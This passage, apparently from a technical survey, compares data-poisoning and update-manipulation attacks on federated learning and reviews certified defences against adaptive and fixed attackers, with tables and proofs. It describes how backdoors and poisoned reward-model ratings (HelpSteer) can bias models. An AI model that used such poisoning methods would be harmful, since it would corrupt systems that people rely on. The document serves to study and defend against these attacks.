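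Fang and colleagues directly compared poisoning data with altering model updates. Their data poisoner had the whole training set and produced 240 poisoned examples, 4% of the data, in ten days on a graphics processor. In ordinary training on one computer, these examples raised the error rate from 10% to 16%. Spread over 20 of 100 participants, they raised it from 10% to 15% under plain averaging and from 23% to 25% under Krum. Altered updates from the same number of devices raised it to 54% under plain averaging and 85% under Krum, even though that attacker had only partial knowledge. Part of the gap may be due to the small amount of poison, since the 20 devices held about 1,200 examples of their own. But in another test, flipping every label on the malicious devices raised a neural network's error rate under the trimmed mean only from 6% to 7%.

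A data poisoner and a participant who writes its own updates therefore differ in power as well as knowledge, as did the attackers who extracted secrets from language models.

### How many devices an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that these studies assume far too many malicious participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent or build a network of hijacked phones, and then keep updating the malicious code to match Google's. Anyone able to do that could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

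"Back to the Drawing Board" considers only two attackers realistic, and they are close to the extremes of adaptive and non-adaptive poisoning. The first breaks into phones, reads the model's parameters whenever the server picks a phone it controls, and sends back any update it chooses. The paper estimates that this attacker could control at most 0.01% of devices. The second changes the data on its devices once, before training starts, and sees neither the model's parameters nor its outputs. It might reach 0.1% of devices because it does not have to break into them. It cannot learn about the model by using the phone's keyboard, because the keyboard's predictions come from a different model than the one being trained.

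The table gives the accuracy they report under plain averaging. Purchase is a set of shoppers' records.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Altered updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different ones for FEMNIST. In that section, poisoned data lowered accuracy by about five points and altered updates by about two, which reverses the order. With a robust combining rule, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point. Shrinking any update that exceeded a fixed length was enough, and it takes much less computation than Krum. Limiting how many examples each device may use also worked well against poisoned data.

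Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this robustness to how rarely the server picks a malicious device. Their experiments used 25 to 50 participants per round. If 0.01% of devices are malicious and the server picks 50, the chance of picking at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.5\%,$$

or about one round in 200. The attacker's feedback is just as rare, since it sees the parameters only in those rounds. If 20% are malicious, practically every round includes some.

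However, they mention that real systems may pick up to 5,000 participants, and the same calculation then gives 39%. Under plain averaging, a single huge update can ruin the model, and they found that this attack gets stronger when the server picks more participants. Their scoring can also understate the damage, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. A model that does well and then collapses still counts as accurate. The case for plain averaging alone is therefore weaker than the table suggests, although a length limit on updates answers both concerns.

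Federated learning among banks or hospitals involves at most about a hundred participants, and the server uses all of them in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought it unlikely that an attacker could break into such an institution and stay there throughout training. Customers who supplied poisoned data to the institutions had no effect on the model, even under plain averaging.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is safe enough in practice. They argue that malware could infect many phones without central control, because their attack needs no coordination. They also simulated 50,000 participants, with only 500 picked per round, and scored attacks by average accuracy over the last tenth of training. Their attack still beat the others in almost all cases.

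That simulation accounts for rare selection, but it doesn't show that a small number of malicious devices would be enough, because 20% of the participants, or 10,000 devices, were malicious. On handwritten digits, their attack overcame five defences with 5% of participants malicious, which is still 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. The two groups mainly disagree about how many phones an attacker could infect, which neither measured.

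FLTrust held up best of the defences Mouri and colleagues tested. Its server keeps a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to updates that point away from the direction those data suggest. Mouri and colleagues' own attack lowered its accuracy on handwritten digits by about 7 points. But FLTrust depends on the trusted data being representative. When Mouri and colleagues skewed them towards some classes, accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

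### A defender who trains against simulated attackers

A server can also change its defence from round to round. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game between the defender and an attacker. The defender first commits to a policy that sets the combining rule and other safeguards in each round according to the current model, without knowing which type of attacker it faces. The attacker then responds.

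They define the two kinds of attacker by what the malicious updates $a_t$ depend on. A non-adaptive attacker of type $\xi$ draws them from a fixed strategy,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\xi(a),$$

which is "independent of the FL training and the defense strategy". The defender then has no opponent to outguess, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process. An adaptive attacker uses a policy that depends on the current model,

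$$a_t \sim \pi_\xi(a \mid \theta_t; \phi),$$

and chooses the policy's settings $\phi$ to get the highest total reward against the defender's policy.

The defender prepares before real training begins:

1. The server builds a simulation from a small sample of real data (200 pictures for CIFAR-10) and a generative model that produces more like them.
2. It draws a type of attack from a list. A fixed attack just runs, while an adaptive attacker uses reinforcement learning to find its best response to the current defence.
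3. The defender changes its policy to one that will do well after some further adjustment, and returns to step 2.
4. In real training, it spends the first 50 to 100 rounds adjusting the policy to the attack it actually meets.

If $p$ stands for the policy's settings and $J$ for the defender's total reward, steps 2 and 3 look for

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(p + \eta \hat{\nabla} J(p),\; \phi^*_\xi,\; \xi)\big],$$

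where $\phi^*_\xi$ is the attacker's best response and the term with $\eta$ is one step of later adjustment. The defender is therefore looking for a good starting point, not a finished defence. Li and colleagues report that the policy failed without the preparation, and also without the later adjustment.

The experiments with fixed attacks used 100 participants and trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. In the table, the first number is accuracy and the second is how often a backdoor worked. With ten classes, chance would give about 10%.

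| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust with a backdoor remover | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 11.2% / 11.7% | 70.8% / 10.4% | 71.1% / 3.7% |
| Simple backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Backdoor with its trigger split among participants | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
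| Fang's attack and split backdoor together | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

The learned defence helped most against the split backdoor, whether that attack was used alone or in combination. Existing defences were about as good against Fang's attack alone. The learned defence also had an advantage because its preparation included each of the single attacks in the table.

In Li and colleagues' curves for learned attacks, a defence trained only on fixed attacks adjusted slowly on handwritten digits and failed to adjust on CIFAR-10. A defence trained against learning attackers adjusted quickly. It also handled Fang's attack, which was not in its training, almost as well as a version trained on that attack. Similarly, training the bandit-playing transformers against adaptive attackers also protected them against fixed ones, but not the reverse. Learned backdoors were harder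 to defend against, and still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end when the defender did not know the trigger and could not reconstruct it during training.

The formal definition does not quite match the experiments. Li and colleagues count Fang's attack as non-adaptive, but it uses a fixed method to compute each update anew from the parameters the server has just sent. The experiments compare attackers who follow a standard method with attackers who have learned to plan against this particular defence, and both kinds read the model in every round.

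### Models that keep adapting after release

Federated training can also continue after release, when devices adjust the model to their users' pictures and the server combines the adjusted versions. In *FedPoisonTTP*, five of ten participants were malicious and poisoned half of their pictures. With one standard combination of methods, honest participants' accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on a ten-class set of distorted pictures and from 68.1% to 55.2% on a hundred-class set.

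The study tested white-box and gray-box versions of eight kinds of poison on both datasets and reports that the white-box version was consistently stronger, but its figures give little support to that claim. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, overall accuracy under the two attackers differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The gray-box attacker did more damage in five of the 16, including the only one with a large difference, 2.4 points. The white-box attacker's average advantage across all 16 was 0.01 points. One white-box entry looks wrong because it lists overall accuracy as 78.14%, while its two components average 74.21%. Using the lower figure would raise the average advantage to 0.26 points.

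Such a small gap is less surprising given that the server still sends the gray-box attacker the shared model, although the attacker lacks the honest participants' pictures and the versions of the model on their devices. It stores the last few shared models, averages the changes between them and subtracts its own contribution to estimate what the others will do next. It then uses the next shared model to correct its surrogate. Both attackers therefore get feedback from real parameters, and the experiment doesn't test an attacker that has to commit all its poison before the first round.

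## Proven limits on the damage from each attacker

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage from any attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has tried, whereas an experiment measures only the damage from the attacks tested.

A certificate against an adaptive attacker also covers a non-adaptive one with the same budget and the same opportunities to insert poison, because the adaptive attacker could follow any plan fixed in advance. But a certificate that covers only non-adaptive attackers may fail against an adaptive one. For example, for the running average $\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,z$, with 5% poison within distance 1 of the true mean, no non-adaptive attacker can push the squared error above 0.0550, but an attacker who watches the estimate can raise it to about 0.0620.

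### One move against a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the damage from an attacker who moves once. The attacker sees $n$ clean examples and adds up to $\varepsilon n$ of its own. The defender discards every example outside an accepted region $\mathcal{F}$ and trains a classifier on the rest. The bound takes four steps:

1. The loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data, if the model does not overfit.
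2. Adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total, because a loss is never negative.
3. The clean examples that the filter discards make little difference to the model.
4. The learner picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that total is no higher than the total at any other $\theta$.

The first and third steps are approximations, so the certificate is approximate too. For any choice of $\theta$, the worst-case loss is at most about

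$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Suppose some $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data, and the worst example the filter accepts has a loss of 0.2. With 30% poison, the bound is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$, whichever examples the attacker picks.

Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm searches for the $\theta$ with the lowest upper bound by repeatedly finding the accepted example with the highest loss, then adjusting $\theta$ to fit that example and the clean data better. The examples it finds are themselves an attack, so they give a lower bound on the worst case. If the loss is convex, meaning it has no false minimum where training could get stuck, the upper and lower bounds on the total training loss converge as the dataset grows.

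They tested this on linear classifiers, with a filter that combined Slab with a limit on each example's distance from the centre of its class. With 30% poison, the certified error rate was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the actual error rate above 4% on either task. Film reviews were much easier to attack because they have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which leaves an attacker a lot of room inside the accepted region. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

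Those results assume a filter that knows the true centre of each class. A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. An attacker with 30% poison shifted the estimated centres, got the filter to accept examples that the ideal filter would have discarded, and raised the error rate on the digits from 1% to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks when the poison was at most 5%.

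The method needs the clean data, so the paper recommends it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a deployed system. It also does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. An attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, which the bound would miss.

### A bound on an attacker who watches every update

Bose and colleagues bound the long-run average damage from an attacker who sees the parameters before every update. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage at parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of examples the attacker may send, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. That update uses the attacker's example $z^{\text{adv}}$ with a fixed probability and a clean one otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the average damage is at most

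$$B = \sup_{\theta,\; z^{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big\}.$$

Any function that assigns a score to each parameter setting gives an upper bound on the average damage. The bound is the largest value, over all settings and allowed poisons, of the current damage plus the expected change in the score.

Bose and colleagues derive this from the theory of linear programming, but there is a shorter argument. By the definition of $B$, whatever the attacker does in round $t$,

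$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t)] \le B + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_t)] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{t+1})].$$

Add up these inequalities for rounds 1 to $T$. Each score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t)] \le B + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_1)] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{T+1})]}{T}.$$

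If $\lambda$ never falls below some fixed number, the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, leaving only $B$. The argument holds however the attacker chooses its poison, even if the attacker remembers the whole training history.

The score accounts for delayed damage. Poison that does little harm now may move the parameters to where later poison does more, and a good $\lambda$ is higher there. If $\lambda$ is zero everywhere, $B$ is just the damage at the worst possible parameters, which is infinite for the running average.

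### The certificate for the running average

For the running average, the damage is $\theta^2$, with the true mean at 0 and clean measurements of variance 1. Take the quadratic score $\lambda(\theta) = c\,\theta^2$, and let $a$ be the attacker's value, between −1 and 1. After one update,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'^2] = 0.81\,\theta^2 + 0.009\,a\,\theta + 0.0095 + 0.0005\,a^2.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $a$ is 1 or −1, on the same side of zero as $\theta$. The sum in the theorem is then

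$$-(0.19c - 1)\,\theta^2 + 0.009\,c\,|\theta| + 0.01\,c.$$

This has a maximum only if $c$ is above $1/0.19 \approx 5.26$. Its highest value over all $\theta$ is

$$B(c) = 0.01\,c + \frac{(0.009\,c)^2}{4\,(0.19\,c - 1)}.$$

Any such $c$ gives a valid certificate, and the lowest comes from $c \approx 5.80$:

$$B \approx 0.0580 + 0.0067 = 0.0647.$$

The worst possible error is between 0.0620, which a known attack achieves, and 0.0647, the certified upper bound. The error without an attack is 0.0526, so the known attack adds 0.0094, and the certificate rules out an increase of more than 0.0121.

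The gap comes from the shape of the score. The error would reach 0.0647 only if the estimate always stayed about 0.25 from the true mean. In practice, the estimate fluctuates and is often close to zero, where a push in its own direction adds little. A score with a different shape could narrow the gap. Bose and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the worst-case damage exactly.

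The theorem limits the average damage over time, so the damage at a particular moment can exceed that limit. It also assumes that poison arrives at random. An attacker who could save its 5% of the measurements for moments when the estimate was already far off would be stronger than the attacker the theorem covers.

Bose and colleagues also used their certificates to design a defence for averages of 20 numbers at once, which adds random noise to each update. They report that it greatly reduced the error under attack. This result is hard to reconcile with the running average, where independent noise raises the error with or without an attack. Noise with the same variance as the clean measurements would double the ordinary error to 0.105 and raise the certificate to about 0.122.

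### Tests on images and ratings

For classifiers, Bose and colleagues combined a quadratic score with further approximations. They tested the result on pairs of classes from three image collections: MNIST's digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A pretrained network turned each picture into 30 numbers, and an online linear classifier learned from those. The attacker supplied 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the examples.

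Bose and colleagues compared each certificate with the most damaging of three attacks. Two used the current parameters to adjust the poison and raise the loss, one in a single large step and the other in many small ones. The third flipped the label of an ordinary example. The loss under the most damaging attack was below the certificate at every level of poison, though they show the size of the gap only in graphs.

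This gap may exist because the certificate is loose, the attacks are weak, or both. The attacks that read the parameters try to raise the loss immediately, and such greedy attackers did little damage in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's experiments with online learners.

The other test used HelpSteer, an open collection of human ratings of a language model's answers. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train a language model. Someone who submits dishonest ratings could make it favour a political group or an unscientific claim. Bose and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 30 numbers extracted from each prompt and answer, and tested helpfulness and correctness ratings separately. When the training step size and the penalty on large weights were badly chosen, the certificate and the losses under attack were both high. Settings with lower certificates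 were more robust.

In both tests, the poison could affect only the final linear layer, because the network that produced the 30 numbers stayed the same. Developers often train the whole network when they build a reward model, but Bose and colleagues leave certificates for that case to future work.

### Following the parameters through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, presented a method that does work for whole neural networks. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter:

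1. Before training, both limits equal the parameter's starting value.
2. For each batch, the method bounds the lowest and highest gradient that any parameters within the limits, and any allowed poison in that batch, could produce.
3. It moves the lower limit by the highest gradient and the upper limit by the lowest.
4. After the last batch, it checks whether all parameters within the limits give the same answer on a test input. If they do, no allowed poison can change that answer.

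Suppose a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. After one step, the parameter lies between $0.9 - 0.04 = 0.86$ and $1.1 + 0.02 = 1.12$.

Bose and colleagues list this work among the guarantees against attackers who cannot respond to training, but its proof also covers attackers who can, because its limits hold for every allowed choice of poison, whatever the attacker knew when choosing it. The budget applies to each batch separately, so the attacker may alter the same example again on a later pass through the data. The proof does require the honest data and their order to stay fixed.

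The limits can be very loose because the method treats the old parameters and the gradient as if they could take their worst values independently. The gap between the limits therefore never shrinks, even when real training would correct an error. In the running average, a difference of 0.01 between two estimates shrinks by 10% with each update and is about 0.00005 after 50 updates. But if the method's limits start 0.01 apart, the gap grows by 10% with each update and reaches 1.17 after 50, even if none of the new data is poisoned.

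Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and they get weaker in deeper networks. Training with the guarantee calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. In one test, a small network learned to recognise an additional abnormality in retinal scans, with 3,000 suspect scans in every batch of 6,000. Its certified accuracy stayed above its accuracy before this extra training until about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong. To cover any kind of poison, not just small changes or wrong labels, the learner must also cap each example's gradient, which can reduce ordinary accuracy.

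### Exact answers for small models

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the limits tighten with more computation. The test used a classifier with 10 parameters, 128 training examples and an attacker who could flip one label. The most precise version of the calculation is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if the attacker changes an example and 0 if not.

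| Method | Total gap between limits, all parameters | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each parameter | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15.2 hours |
| Mixed-integer program, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

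If the attacker can flip only one label, the defender could find the exact limits by retraining the model 128 times. The researchers ran this check and found that, for every parameter, some flip reached each limit from the last row. Retraining soon becomes impractical as the attacker can flip more labels, since there are more than 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100.

Sosnin and colleagues' 2026 method expresses the poison, all of training and the final test as a single optimization problem. Every solution to this problem is a working attack, and every proven upper limit on the damage is a certificate. When the damage from the best attack found equals the lowest proven limit, the defender knows the exact worst case. The method has succeeded only on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten input features. In one test the attacker could replace 8 of 80 flower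 measurements, and in another it could shift 50 of 320 medical outcomes by up to 0.5.

The computer had an hour for each problem. On a set of 100 artificial points, it proved the exact worst case only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more, its certificate was still valid but might not be tight. The methods that needed less computation guaranteed only 0% accuracy in these tests because the datasets were so small.

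Each guarantee still holds for only one seed, and so for only one batch order. Each poisoned example must also take the original's place in that order. The defender can compute the certificate for the order it used, but computing it for every possible order would take far too long.

If the attacker does not know the order of the training examples, the defender can use a weaker guarantee that holds with high probability. Suppose a learner processes 10,000 examples once, in batches of 100, and 50 of them are poisoned. An attacker who controls the order could put all 50 in one batch. If the order is random, there is a more than 98% chance that no batch contains more than four. A method that limits the poison in each batch then has to allow for four poisoned examples instead of 50. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can learn the order and add poison to a batch of its choice.

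### When the attacker reacts between retrainings

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation provides another type of certificate. The defender divides the training set into many separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each example goes to one model, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote. If 2,000 of 3,000 models classify a picture as a 7 and the other 1,000 classify it as a 1, an attacker must change 500 votes to produce a tie, so no set of 499 poisoned examples can change the result.

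Suppose a company retrains all 3,000 models from scratch every week, and the attacker inspects them before adding more poison. The guarantee still holds for each new version, because it covers any 499 poisoned examples, however the attacker chose them. But the limit applies to all the poison in the data, not just each week's addition. An attacker who adds 100 examples a week exceeds it in the fifth week, unless the company discards old data. The company also has to count the votes again after each retraining, since a narrower majority gives a lower limit.

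The same reasoning applies to any certificate that covers every poisoned dataset within a budget, as long as the final model depends only on the final dataset. So Steinhardt and colleagues' bound still holds if the company refits its classifier from scratch each time and the total share of poison stays within $\varepsilon$.

Two common practices can break such a guarantee. If the company starts each new model from the previous one's parameters, poison it has since deleted may still affect the new model, so the limit has to include that poison. If a guarantee relies on a random choice, such as the order of the data, it may fail unless the company makes a new random choice after each round of poison.

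The most serious problem arises when the current model affects which honest data the company collects. In a spam filter that trains only on the mistakes its users correct, a poisoned message can change which honest messages enter the next training set. Those honest messages may be used to train many of the 3,000 models, so one poisoned message could change many votes. A certificate that counts only the attacker's own examples then understates the damage.

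### The price of planning for the stronger attacker

Splitting the training data among many models gives strong guarantees for large models, but it lowers accuracy and takes a lot of storage. With 3,000 models, each learns from about 20 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, and the defender must store all 3,000. Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 method needs only one model, but in their comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, it never certified a higher accuracy than splitting. It did better than randomised smoothing, a method for linear models, only when the attacker could flip just a few labels.

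Bose and colleagues' certificates do not require thousands of models, but they cover only averages and linear classifiers so far. They also make the cost in accuracy explicit. If $b(\phi)$ is the ordinary loss of a learner with settings $\phi$ and $c(\phi)$ is its certificate, they choose the settings that minimise the average of

$$b(\phi) + \kappa\, c(\phi)$$

over a range of similar tasks. A larger $\kappa$ gives more protection and usually a higher ordinary loss.

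Giving each new measurement in the running average a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1 lowers the certificate from 0.0647 to 0.0100, but it also slows learning. After a sudden change in the true mean, the estimate takes about 69 updates to move halfway to the new mean, instead of about 7. A shop that tracks seasonal demand might lose more from this delay than from the attack.

Slower learning is unnecessary if no attacker can watch the estimate and respond to it. Against committed attackers, an operator using the original running average needs to allow for only 0.0024 above its ordinary error, a fifth of the 0.0121 in the certificate for the adaptive attacker. An operator who could tolerate an error of 0.06 could keep the faster learner.

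Relying on the weaker guarantee is easier to justify when the attacker must finish changing the data before the model is trained. Hiding the parameters is not enough, because an attacker may be able to infer them from the model's answers. A hospital, for example, can close its dataset, record a cryptographic hash of the files, and only then train a model from new random parameters. The attacker then sees the model too late to tailor the poisoned data to it. If the hospital later reopens the dataset for a second version, the attacker can use what it learned from the first.
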